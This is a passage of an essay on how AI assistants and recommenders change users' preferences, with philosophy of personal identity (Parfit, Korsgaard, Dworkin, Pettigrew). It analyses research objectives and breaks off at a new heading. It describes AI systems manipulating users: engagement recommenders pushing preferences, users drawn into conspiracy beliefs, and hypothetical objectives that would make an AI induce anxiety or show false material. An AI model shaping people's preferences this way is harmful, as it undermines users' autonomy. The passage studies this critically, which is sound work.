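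The assistant could therefore tell the man that for a year it chose the stories he was most likely to open, show him how the share of crime stories grew, and ask whether he minds. This is a better question than "Are you happy with your news?" because he may like crime stories and still dislike how he came to like them. The change can still influence his answer, since someone who now thinks that crime is the only important news may be grateful to whatever convinced him. But the digest gave him no particular reason to approve of choosing news by clicks, so his opinion of the method has probably changed less than his opinion of the stories.

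The test is weaker when the influence has also changed how people judge influence. A user who has spent months treating an assistant as an authority may look back at the whole history and see nothing wrong with having obeyed the assistant. Christman's conditions exclude this user's approval if the dependence prevents clear reflection, but somebody has to decide whether it does. That judgment can't rest on the user's approval, and a company that profits from the dependence is badly placed to make it.

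### A constraint judged from the end

Kanwal and Tran turn reflective endorsement into a constraint on what an AI may do. They ask how dissatisfied the person would be with everything that happened, judged by the person's preferences at the end of a chosen period. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would have preferred some readily available alternative. The AI may pursue the person's well-being only in ways that keep this dissatisfaction below a set limit.

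The constraint rules out leaving Derek, the reluctant poet, in a life he has come to hate. But, like final reward, it allows converting Bob, who ends up satisfied. It also allows leaving Bob alone, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two. An AI could also still pass the constraint by letting Derek's ambition return just before the end date. Kanwal and Tran mention that the person could instead judge over a longer window, which would make that harder but wouldn't help with Bob, who stays satisfied for as long as his feed continues.

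They also forbid the AI to increase, on average, the factual errors that a person's preferences depend on. This second constraint would rule out Bob's feed. It would also cover the Claude users who came to believe in conspiracies, as long as somebody could establish that the beliefs were false. A third constraint limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals and values, but it offers little protection here because a conversion thorough enough to change all three would leave no conflict to detect.

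The crime digest could satisfy all three. Its stories are true, and by the end of the year the man is content with what he reads, and his wants and values may agree. Only a further limit, on how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences, might rule it out. To apply that limit, a developer would have to estimate what the man would have cared about after a year without the digest.

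## Can an AI be judged against how preferences would have changed without it?

The man with the crime digest would have changed somewhat over the year even without it. He might have had a child, moved to another town or grown bored with politics. An assistant that kept serving the preferences he had last January would ignore these changes, while one that served his current preferences would accept its own influence on them. A third option is to compare him with the person he would have become without the assistant. Only the changes the assistant caused would then need to be justified, however much he changed for other reasons.

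*Natural preference evolution* is how a person's preferences would have changed had the AI not acted. Carroll and colleagues define it using an *inaction policy*, under which the AI does nothing at every step. Because chance affects people's lives, the person could go through many different sequences of cognitive states under this policy, each with some probability. The AI influences the person if its actual policy changes any of these probabilities. Such a change counts as influence whether it is good or bad, intended or not.

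### Two objectives based on natural change

The *natural-shifts objective* scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing. Since nobody can know these for certain, it takes an average over the possibilities. The score for step t is

Σ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where the sum covers every cognitive state θ the person could be in. If a woman would have tired of nightclubs by 40, the assistant stops recommending them when she is 40, so this objective avoids the lock-in of initial reward. It also protects Bob. Without the feed he would have stayed unconvinced, so his unchanged self scores every step and the AI leaves him alone.

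But the objective only determines whose scores count, so the AI may still change the actual person if the person they would have been without it would approve of the results. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI could make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Without the AI, he would have kept wanting two, and judged by that preference, each day's score rises from −1 to 0. The anxious man scores the same days at −5, but his scores don't count, so under this objective the AI should make him anxious.

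Under the *constrained objective*, the AI picks the policy with the highest real-time reward from those that let the person's preferences change as they would have without the AI. The table shows what the AI should do under each objective.

| Person | Natural-shifts objective | Constrained objective |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, starting unchanged | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Diana, starting tired | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |
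| Derek, the reluctant poet | Push him into poetry | Leave him alone |
| The news reader | Clickbait | Ordinary news |
| The man who wants more water | Make him anxious | Leave him alone |

Every entry in the last column amounts to doing nothing, because Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the feed's default. That is fine for Bob, but it rules out Diana's nudges and most of what people want from a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Taken literally, the constraint is even stricter, because cognitive states include beliefs. An assistant would violate it by telling a man that his favorite restaurant had closed. A usable version would have to exempt some influence, such as true information that the person wants, and that exemption might also cover the crime digest.

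### Earlier work on recommender systems

Both objectives build on research into recommenders, the systems that choose articles and videos for users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how a recommender would change its users before it was released. They trained a model on 7,500 short histories of what simulated users saw and chose, and tested it on another 2,500. The model estimated what the users wanted and how that was shifting almost as well as a method that was given the exact rules for how the simulated users changed. The researchers could then simulate the same kind of user with a different recommender.

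Ideally, the researchers would have defined natural change as how the preferences of someone who can see and take in everything available would change. Nobody has data on such people, so the researchers instead used the changes expected under a recommender that picks items at random. They then trained one recommender to maximize long-term engagement and another to maximize the sum of three scores for the items users chose, based on the users' current, initial and natural preferences.

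| Preferences used for scoring | Trained on engagement only | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender pushed users toward preferences that made their choices more predictable. Judged by their initial or natural preferences, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The second kept users much closer to their initial and natural preferences, but engagement was about 30% lower. The paper calls this loss slight, though it might matter more to a company that sells advertising.

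The second recommender's higher total, 16.05 against 6.33, is unsurprising because the researchers trained it on that total. Training on the learned model, without access to the users' true preferences, produced a total of 15.52, which is more encouraging. But the researchers deliberately built a setting that rewards manipulation, and real people's preferences depend on much more than which items they expect to see.

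In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to remove the AI's incentive to change people instead of penalizing the change. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as someone's political beliefs. A *path-specific objective* counts all of an action's effects on the score except those that pass through the delicate part. For example, a recommender gets credit when a reader likes an article, but not when the article makes the reader's later tastes easier to predict. Developers calculate this by scoring the AI's actions as though the reader's preferences were following their natural course.

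In a toy example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay put, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, an assistant trained this way could adapt to a user's new preferences without an incentive to produce them.

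Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a news service. They estimated readers' natural preferences by using random recommendations, by assuming that each reader would slowly grow fonder of their favorite topic, or by holding preferences fixed. All three methods slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulated readers came to like whatever they saw more, so even random recommendations changed their preferences.

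An AI with no incentive to change people can still change them as a side effect. The method is safe only if such side effects are mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability* and consider hard to prove. This condition would fail, for example, if the articles a person finds most interesting also radicalize them. The method is also hard to apply because experiments alone can't reveal the effects along each causal path over several steps, so developers have to add assumptions about how people would have responded.

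*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this work to intention. By its definition, an AI intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the AI's decision to the AI's score. An AI with a path-specific objective would therefore not count as intentionally changing a user's preferences. That may matter when assigning blame, but preferences can change without such intent, as the man's did when the crime digest picked only stories he was likely to open.

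### What a 15-point gap shows

Suppose a developer recruits 200 similar people who play chess and tosses a coin to decide who gets an assistant. After a year, 40 of the 100 people without the assistant have stopped playing, compared with 55 of the 100 who have it. About 40 of the people with the assistant would probably have stopped anyway, so the best estimate is that it made 15 more people in every 100 stop. With groups this small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 1 to 29.

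Even if the 15-point estimate is exactly right, the developer can't tell which users the assistant affected. Perhaps 40 people would have stopped regardless and 15 stopped because of the assistant. At the other extreme, the assistant kept those 40 people playing and made 55 others stop. The gap is 15 points either way, but the assistant changed the outcome for 15 people in the first case and 95 in the second. The probability that it caused any given one of the 55 to stop is therefore between 27% (15 in 55) and 100%. Repeating the experiment with more people wouldn't narrow that range.

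A gap of zero doesn't prove that the assistant had no influence, either. If 40 people in each group had dropped chess, the assistant might have affected nobody, or it might have kept 40 people playing and made 40 others stop. A developer who checked the constrained objective only against group averages would miss these offsetting effects. The averages also don't show whether the change was good. If the interest were online gambling instead of chess, the developer would present the same 15-point gap as a benefit.

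### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind among 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

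Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. There was no significant effect on mood or broader well-being. In about 8% of written responses, people in the two-week group described turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

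All participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably leaves out the people who depend on it most. They also knew how long they had to abstain. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others, and about a fifth of those who completed it hadn't fully kept to the ban.

The experiment measured how people felt and what they did, but not whether they came to want different things. Its closest measure was a follow-up question about AI use, which the two-week group said had fallen. That might reflect a new preference, though usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. To measure natural preference evolution, researchers would have to ask both groups what they care about before and after a period much longer than two weeks.

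Asking users what they think of their assistant wouldn't replace the comparison group. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that personalizing an AI changed people's decisions without detectably changing how they evaluated it. People felt more influenced when the AI tailored its help to their context, but noticing the influence didn't seem to help them resist it.

### What would it mean for an assistant to do nothing?

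For a social media feed, doing nothing could mean listing posts by date. Carroll and colleagues note that this is perhaps the most common baseline in studies of whether platforms amplify some content, and that other studies have used random posts, a different recommender or no platform at all. The same feed can look influential or harmless depending on the baseline.

The choice is harder for an assistant that people already rely on. If it has managed a woman's medication reminders for three years, a week without them means missed doses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the same problem with a self-driving car. On a winding road, a car that does nothing will crash, so a penalty measured against doing nothing wouldn't discourage the car from spilling coffee. They suggest a better default, such as following the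 road, but admit that one is hard to define for every task.

An assistant's equivalent of following the road might be a plain version that sends reminders and answers questions but has no memory or personalization. Comparing the two versions would show how memory and personalization affect people. It wouldn't show how having an assistant at all affects them, but a company could run the test next month and act on the result. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is often hard to define in practice, and see this as a reason for extra caution about influence.

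### Which starting point?

Krakovna and colleagues studied how to stop robots from causing damage while carrying out a task. They subtracted a penalty from the robot's reward based on how far the world had moved from a baseline, and compared three baselines.

The first baseline is the world as it was at the start. In a simulated sushi restaurant, using this baseline leads the robot to take a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it, because eating it can't be undone. An assistant that compared its user's preferences with those they had on the first day would likewise try to stop them from outgrowing old tastes.

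The second baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had never acted. The robot now leaves the sushi alone, but in another simulation it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact.

People could suffer something similar. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for helping a woman lose her desire to smoke, and loses 1 point for every week in which her desires differ from what they would have been without it. Without the assistant, she would have kept wanting to smoke. If it helps her and does nothing more, it scores 10 − 52 = −42 over a year. If it revives her craving after a week, it scores 10 − 1 = 9.

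The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, compares each step with doing nothing at that step only. The assistant then loses 1 point in the week she changes and none afterward, so it scores 9 if it leaves her free of the craving and 8 if it brings the craving back. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, this baseline with a correction for delayed effects avoided both the sushi and vase problems.

But a stepwise comparison always starts from the person as they are now. After a year of crime stories, one more day of them hardly changes the man. A limit on each step would let the digest shift his preferences a little every week for years. Kanwal and Tran propose two limits, one on the shift at any single step and one on the total over a chosen period, both measured against a baseline policy. Unlike the constrained objective, this allows some influence, but developers have to choose the limits and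 the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

The most complete comparison would be with a world without any AI, which nobody can observe. Participants who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks may already have been changed by using it, and the drop in loneliness was larger among people who had held their accounts for longer. They also still lived among AI users. A child who grows up with an assistant has no preferences from before using it to serve as a baseline.

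### Why should natural change count as good?

Without an assistant, a person's preferences still change under pressure from advertisers, friends, employers and other companies' algorithms. The natural-shifts objective uses whatever preferences result. Suppose Bob's friends believe in conspiracy theories and, with probability p, would have converted him by now. If his two selves score the options as in the original example, showing him the material scores 100p − 100(1 − p) for this step, while doing nothing scores 10(1 − p) − 100p. The first is larger once p is above about 35%, so under this objective the AI should show Bob conspiracy theories he doesn't believe, because he might well have come to believe them anyway.

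Someone who favors the comparison could reply that it is meant to establish responsibility. Bob's friends are responsible for what they tell him, and the company is responsible for its AI. There is also some reason to watch an assistant more closely than a friend or a billboard, since it may talk to millions of people, know each one's history and face no competing advice in the conversation. This supports measuring how the assistant changes people's preferences, but not training it to reproduce whatever would have happened without it.

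In their recommender study, Carroll and colleagues use natural change more modestly. They treat it as one kind of shift that is probably safe, and large departures from it as a reason to investigate. If an assistant's users gave up gambling unusually often, that would prompt an investigation. The investigators could approve of the change, but only by some standard other than natural change, and they might find that the users' earlier and later selves disagree about it.

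## Why should a future self have any say over the present one?

A person's earlier and later selves can disagree even when no AI has influenced either. Suppose a healthy man of 25 asks his assistant to help him cash in his pension and spend the money on a year of travel. He has read the figures and thought about it for months. He knows he will be poorer at 70, and says he doesn't much care what happens to that old man.

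Most people would call someone who disregards his future self imprudent. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a rational person cares as much about how they will feel in a year as about how they will feel in a minute. They may discount the distant future because it is uncertain, but not because it is distant. Thomas Nagel defended a similar view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that someone who will have a reason to speak Italian when they are in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning it now, whether or not they feel like it. Nagel thought that people who deny this fail to see the present as just one time among others in their lives.

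Nagel allowed an exception for some changes in values. He imagined someone who loves risk and strong emotion but expects to value security, wealth and tranquility in twenty years. If this person is convinced that those later values are worthless, he may refuse to give them any weight now. So caring equally about one's whole future doesn't always mean deferring to what one will later want. A man of 25 can accept that going hungry at 70 would be as bad as going hungry today, and still see no reason to pay for cruises he may want by then.

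### Survival as a matter of degree

Derek Parfit rejected equal concern because of his view of what a person is. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he compared people to nations. The Norman Conquest changed England so much that historians might disagree about whether the same nation survived. But once they knew exactly which people and institutions had continued, there would be nothing left to discover. On Parfit's view, called *reductionism about personal identity*, being the same person over time likewise consists only in physical and psychological connections, which come in degrees.

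An eighteenth-century story by Thomas Reid illustrates the two psychological relations that matter here. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but not the flogging. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Memory links the general directly to the officer but not to the boy. *Psychological continuity* is a chain of such links, and it joins all three. Connectedness comes in degrees because the links vary in number and strength, whereas continuity either holds or doesn't.

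In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) used connectedness to argue against equal concern for all parts of one's future. A man of 25 will have far fewer links to himself at 70 than to himself next year. When an important relation holds to a lesser degree, as in a weaker friendship, it isn't irrational to think it less important. So he isn't irrational to care less about his old age than about next year.

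One could reply that he will be just as much himself at 70. Parfit agreed, but thought this too trivial to show that he must care equally about himself at that age. In one sense, a woman's cousins are as much her relatives as her children are, and since Darwin we know that birds are her relatives too. It doesn't follow that she must leave them all equal shares in her will.

Parfit claimed that people are permitted, but not required, to care less about their distant selves. How much less depends on how far their connections to those selves weaken, not on time itself, and he thought that someone may be as closely connected to themselves in five years as in five minutes. The man who cancels his gym session therefore can't use Parfit's argument as an excuse, because he will have hardly changed by the time he would enjoy the benefits.

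The argument also has a gap, which Parfit later acknowledged, crediting Shelly Kagan. Many relations matter less when they are weaker, but a person's relation to their own future might be an exception. Parfit then relied directly on the claim that connectedness is one of his reasons for caring about his future. Someone who thinks continuity is reason enough can deny this.

People seem to discount the future roughly as Parfit allowed. Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky (2011) found that people became less willing to wait for a larger reward after reading that their identity would soon change a lot. This suggests that an assistant could make the man save less just by telling him he will be "a different person" at 70, though it doesn't show that people are right to discount this way.

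### The Russian nobleman

In Parfit's best-known example, a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

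Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the other person from it, as long as his mind is clear. Parfit later compared this to a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat. The troops should retreat. The middle-aged nobleman isn't drunk, addicted or ill, so his wife can think she is still bound only if she believes she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her. Parfit thought she could sincerely believe this.

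In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that Parfit applies his view to only part of the story. According to Parfit, people can bind only their present selves, so the young man had no right to give away land that a later self would inherit. The wife has probably changed over twenty years too, and may no longer be bound by her promise. The husband still has many of his memories and traits, so he presumably keeps some power to release her from it. Beck adds that if losing his ideals amounts to death, she is now his widow, and a document that requires his wife's consent no longer gives her a say.

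Suppose the nobleman had given control of the document to an AI assistant instead of his wife. She loved the young man and might feel that she was betraying him, but the assistant has no such bond with him. By the time he asks to revoke the document, the company may have replaced the assistant's model a dozen times. Still, his instruction was definite and sincere, and he foresaw exactly the change that has since happened.

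We may side with the young socialist largely because we sympathize with his cause. Suppose a young landowner despises the peasants, fears that he will grow generous with age, and asks the assistant to block any later gift. He would be no more closely connected to his later self than the socialist is to his, yet few people would want the assistant to obey. Weak connections therefore can't explain why the young socialist should get his way.

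The peasants' interests provide a better explanation. If they knew about the gift and planned their lives around it, they may have a claim of their own, and the assistant shouldn't quietly help the nobleman take the land back. If the decision affected only him, the assistant should show him what he wrote as a young man, including his reasons, and then do what he asks now. His case differs from that of someone who binds himself against temptation, because nobody expects him to return to his old view the next morning. The assistant should also have told the young man that it wouldn't hold him to his instruction for life, so that he could see a lawyer instead.

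### Two opposite conclusions

Reductionism seems to support both helping the man spend his pension and stopping him. If he is only weakly connected to himself at 70, he has less reason to give up a year's travel for that later self, so the assistant should help him. But the weak connection also makes the older man almost a stranger, whom he would be leaving in poverty, so the assistant may have a reason to stop him.

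Parfit ended his 1982 paper by asking whether his view strengthens the case for paternalism, and two years later he answered that it does. He described a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may kill him painfully fifty years later. Parfit argued that we have no general right to stop people from acting irrationally, but we may stop them from doing serious wrong, and it is wrong to do to a future self what it would be wrong to do to someone else. Future selves, like future generations, cannot defend themselves against what we do now.

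The first conclusion, that the assistant should simply help, rests on confusing the man's position with the assistant's. On Parfit's argument, the man may care less about his old age because of how he is related to it, but the assistant isn't related in that way to the man at any age. Similarly, a father may care more about his own children than about the neighbors', but that gives the local doctor no reason to treat the neighbors' children worse. If the assistant should help the man spend the money, it must be for some other reason, such as his right to run his own life.

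The case for interfering has limits too. If a person's selves are like separate people, forcing the young man to save makes one person pay for another's comfort. Parfit himself noted that it may seem unfair to impose a hardship on a child for the benefit of the adult he will become. People also have stronger duties not to injure strangers than to support them. Smoking injures the later self, while spending the pension on travel mostly leaves him without support, so the comparison with strangers justifies interfering more with smoking than with travel.

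The connections between a person's present and future selves are weakest over decades, which is also when predictions about what someone will want are least reliable. An assistant can be fairly sure that the man will want working lungs and enough to live on at 70, but it can only guess whether he will regret his travels. Concern for his later self is therefore a reason to protect his health, a basic income and his ability to change course, but only a weak reason to steer him toward the values the assistant expects him to have. The assistant could show him what he would have at 70 if he withdrew only half the money, and then follow his decision.

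### One life to lead

Christine Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* argues that even if Parfit is right about identity, people have practical reasons to see themselves as one person over time. She first considers what unifies a person at a single moment. Surgeons have sometimes cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, and in some experiments the halves then work separately. But they share one body, so they have to act together. In the same way, everyone has to settle conflicts among their desires, because they can't act on all of them.

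The need to act also unites a person over time. Careers, friendships and exercise make sense only as activities that continue over time. So the man of 25 can't work out what his "present self" wants before deciding whether to cooperate with his later selves, because much of what he wants now is already about the future. Korsgaard concludes that the idea of a merely present self has no clear content.

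Korsgaard's argument is a good reply to someone who claims to live only for the moment, but it reaches only as far as that person's plans. A man who plans to travel until his money runs out identifies with himself at 26, not at 70. The argument is also better at explaining why his present plans should matter later than why his later wishes should matter now. Korsgaard's reply to Parfit is inspired by Immanuel Kant, and Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that such replies fail.

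Korsgaard's most useful claim for an assistant is that someone can become very different and remain the same person if they brought about the change or are responsible for it. She thinks a change that comes wholly from outside breaks the continuity that matters. On this view, a nobleman who gave up socialism after years of argument and running an estate is revising his own plan. The man with the crime digest has a weaker claim that his new interest is his own, though he did choose which stories to open. Korsgaard leaves open harder cases, such as someone changed by a tragedy.

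Other philosophers doubt that identity settles these questions. Shoemaker (2005), in *Personal identity and ethics*, suggests that different practical concerns may relate to identity in very different ways. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, reports that Shoemaker and Eric Olson think self-concern and moral responsibility don't depend on whether someone is strictly the same individual, but Gurba disagrees.

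Assistants already have to treat a person's obligations and preferences separately. A man of 50 still owes the mortgage he took out at 30, however much he has changed, but the news topics he chose at 30 are a poor guide to what he wants to read now. So an old instruction doesn't still apply just because the same person gave it. Separating these questions doesn't show that people should care equally about every part of their future, though, because how much they should care may still depend on their psychological connections to their future selves.

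### Margo's directive

In an advance directive, a person states what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that directives work best when the patient is permanently unconscious and has no new interests that could conflict with the old ones. People with dementia often have new interests that could conflict with their old ones.

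The usual example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. As Matilda Carter recounts in *Advance Directives* (2022), Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and was one of the happiest people Firlik had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that she had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

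Dworkin thought that Margo's doctors should follow the directive. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished people's *experiential interests* in having enjoyable experiences from their *critical interests* in what they think makes their life a good one. Margo can no longer judge her life as a whole, so he thought her last such judgment should stand. It didn't matter to him that she has forgotten it. We can do something for a person's sake without their ever knowing, as when we preserve a dead sailor's beloved boat.

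Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, sides with the present patient. Treatment can affect only the present and the future, so she sees no point in serving interests that Margo no longer has. The earlier Margo also didn't know what living with dementia would be like or what treatments would exist.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock (1990) thought that if dementia has produced a new person, the earlier one has no right to run her life. But if the patient is no longer a person at all, they thought the earlier person keeps "something like a property right" over her, much as people have a say over their own corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the second claim controversial when the patient is still conscious, as Margo clearly is.

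Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things, such as their family ties, even if they are too confused to act on those values alone. Valuing something is more than wanting it, because people think they are right to value it and their self-respect is tied to it. For Jaworska, a patient who can still value things has authority over her care, and her carers should help her act on her values. This is a strong reply to Dworkin, who respects the directive because it expressed what Margo valued. The reply is weaker if Margo now enjoys painting but doesn't value it.

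In 2016, a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, after secretly putting a sedative in her coffee. Her directive had asked for euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right, and she had since given mixed signals. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019. The following year, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on a written request from a patient who can no longer express their will because of advanced dementia.

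### A healthy person who has changed their mind

All these views of Margo imply that a healthy person who has changed their mind isn't bound by their earlier wishes. Dworkin gives the earlier self authority only because the later one can't judge her life as a whole, which the middle-aged nobleman can. Dresser focuses on the person who must live with the decision. For Buchanan and Brock, the nobleman is either the same person, who may revise his plans, or a new person, whom the old one may not control. He also has values, so he easily passes Jaworska's test. Developers therefore can't use the analogy with advance directives to justify holding healthy users to their old instructions.

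Dresser's point about missing information does apply to healthy people. A 25-year-old who gives instructions for his old age knows little about being old, just as the earlier Margo knew little about living with dementia. Carter remembers being certain at 18 that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music, then giving up that belief after looking more honestly at how bad the band was.

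Carter advises looking at the reasons behind a directive. She imagines that Margo refused resuscitation because she didn't want to live with dementia and because she didn't want to suffer a violent procedure that was unlikely to work. Margo's present happiness undermines the first reason but not the second, so her doctors should still not resuscitate her. An assistant can treat old instructions in the same way. Suppose a user once told it never to suggest flights, because she was afraid of flying and wanted to cut her emissions. If she later mentions that she has lost her fear, the assistant shouldn't assume that the instruction has lapsed, but it can ask whether she still wants to avoid flying because of the emissions.

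## Can the preferences of one life be added up?

Dworkin sided with the Margo who signed the directive, and Dresser with the Margo who paints. Another option is to give every self a share in the decision. This requires *intrapersonal aggregation*, which means combining the preferences one person holds at different times into a single ranking. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains how to do this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). He had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change what he valued. He came to think that someone facing such a choice should decide on behalf of a group made up of their past, present and future selves, which he calls a "corporate entity".

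### A weighted sum

In Pettigrew's account, each self gives every outcome a number for how much that self values it. The person multiplies each number by a weight for that self, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds up the results. If they don't know how an option will turn out, they do this for each possible outcome and average the totals by how likely the outcomes are:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [w₁U₁(s) + w₂U₂(s) + … + wₙUₙ(s)]

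Here a is an option, s is one way things could turn out, P(s | a) is how likely s is if the person chooses a, Uᵢ(s) is the value that self i gives to s, and wᵢ is that self's weight. Pettigrew takes the probabilities from the present self alone because someone deciding for a group can use their own best estimate of the facts without wronging anyone, but the others could fairly complain if only the decider's values counted.

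Suppose Ruth, a nurse, is choosing between a job at a city hospital and one at a village clinic. She has preferred the hospital in the past and still does, but she expects to prefer the clinic in ten years, whichever job she takes.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital | 6 | 8 | 2 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
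| Village clinic | 3 | 4 | 9 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

The hospital wins with the first set of weights and the clinic with the second. But if we keep the first set and double the future self's numbers, to 4 and 18, the clinic wins by 8.0 to 6.4. Her future self still prefers the clinic and would take the same risks to get it. So the result depends on the weights and on how one self's numbers are scaled relative to another's.

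Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a compromise should be no further from each self's values than it has to be. Suppose someone proposed 5 for the hospital and 3 for the clinic as Ruth's overall values. On a graph with one axis for each job, that point is further from all three of her selves than the point 5.7 and 3.5. Pettigrew shows that a point closer to every self exists exactly when the proposed values are not a weighted average of the selves' values. This is a good reason to average if the aim is to be close to every self, but it doesn't help us choose the weights.

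### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts hardly any limits on the weights. Following Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present self, and he counts shared values and past sacrifices as connections too.

Pettigrew objects to giving a person's present and future selves equal weight, though it might seem fairer, because someone who had to count their self in fifty years as much as their present self would feel alienated from their own decisions. But if the present self always gets extra weight, the weights change as time passes, and so do the person's choices. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who pays a little in the morning for a ticket to one musical instead of taking a free ticket to another, then pays again in the afternoon to switch to the ticket they could have had for free.

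Economists often treat such losses as proof of irrationality. Pettigrew replies that the person has no reason to expect exactly that pair of offers. This reply is less reassuring if a shopping assistant can predict when a customer's preferences will change, because the company behind it could then make those offers.

If the weights are up to the person, an assistant that chose them without saying so would be making much of the decision itself. It could instead tell Ruth at what weights the result changes. With her past self's weight fixed at 0.2, the hospital scores higher as long as her present self's weight is above about 0.45. She may find it easier to say whether her present wishes deserve that much weight than to choose three exact weights.

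### Do abandoned wishes count?

Ruth's past self has only a fifth of the weight, but it determines the first result. If she ignores that self and leaves the other two weights at 0.5 and 0.3, the hospital gets 4.6 and the clinic 4.7.

When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He later asked whether that old desire gave him any reason to write poems. Hare had wanted to be an engine driver as a small boy, and wondered whether this should matter if someone offered him the job just as he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

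Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, argues that what someone should do for their own good depends on how they feel about a life when they are actually leading it, not on how they would have felt about a life they never led. This doesn't clearly exclude old wishes, because a boy who wanted to drive trains and grew up to be a scholar had that wish during an earlier part of the same life.

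Brandt also discussed the case of a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed. If past wishes don't count, he should apparently send for one. Brandt answered that the new wish could be ignored because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew points out that if neither the old wishes nor the new one counts, the man has nothing left to base his decision on. Pettigrew suspects that the man's values haven't changed and that terror is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts this with an atheist who converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured in a car accident on her way home. She seems entitled to a priest because her values have changed.

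Pettigrew's own argument for giving weight to past wishes is based on the sacrifices a person's earlier self made. He imagines Blandine, who spent years practicing music and studying while her friends went out. She has suddenly lost interest in music and wants to study physics, but she wouldn't have her university place without those evenings of study. He compares her to a student whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her. The student may reasonably let her grandmother's wishes influence whether she goes to university, and Blandine may do the same with the wishes of her younger self.

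Pettigrew goes further and argues that people are sometimes obliged to give such wishes some weight, if the benefit was fair and the sacrifice genuine. He doesn't count it as a sacrifice if the person intended to get something in return. If the grandmother taught the girl so that she would go to university, she was making an investment, but if she wanted the girl to be able to choose, she was making a sacrifice. Similarly, if Blandine studied in order to become a musician, her older self doesn't have to give that ambition any weight, but if she studied to keep her options open, her older self does have to give it some. This is odd, because the obligation is missing in the case where the younger self cared most about becoming a musician.

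An assistant would also have trouble applying this test. It may have a record that a user wanted to be a musician at 17, but it is unlikely to know what she gave up or why.

### Comparing one self's scale with another's

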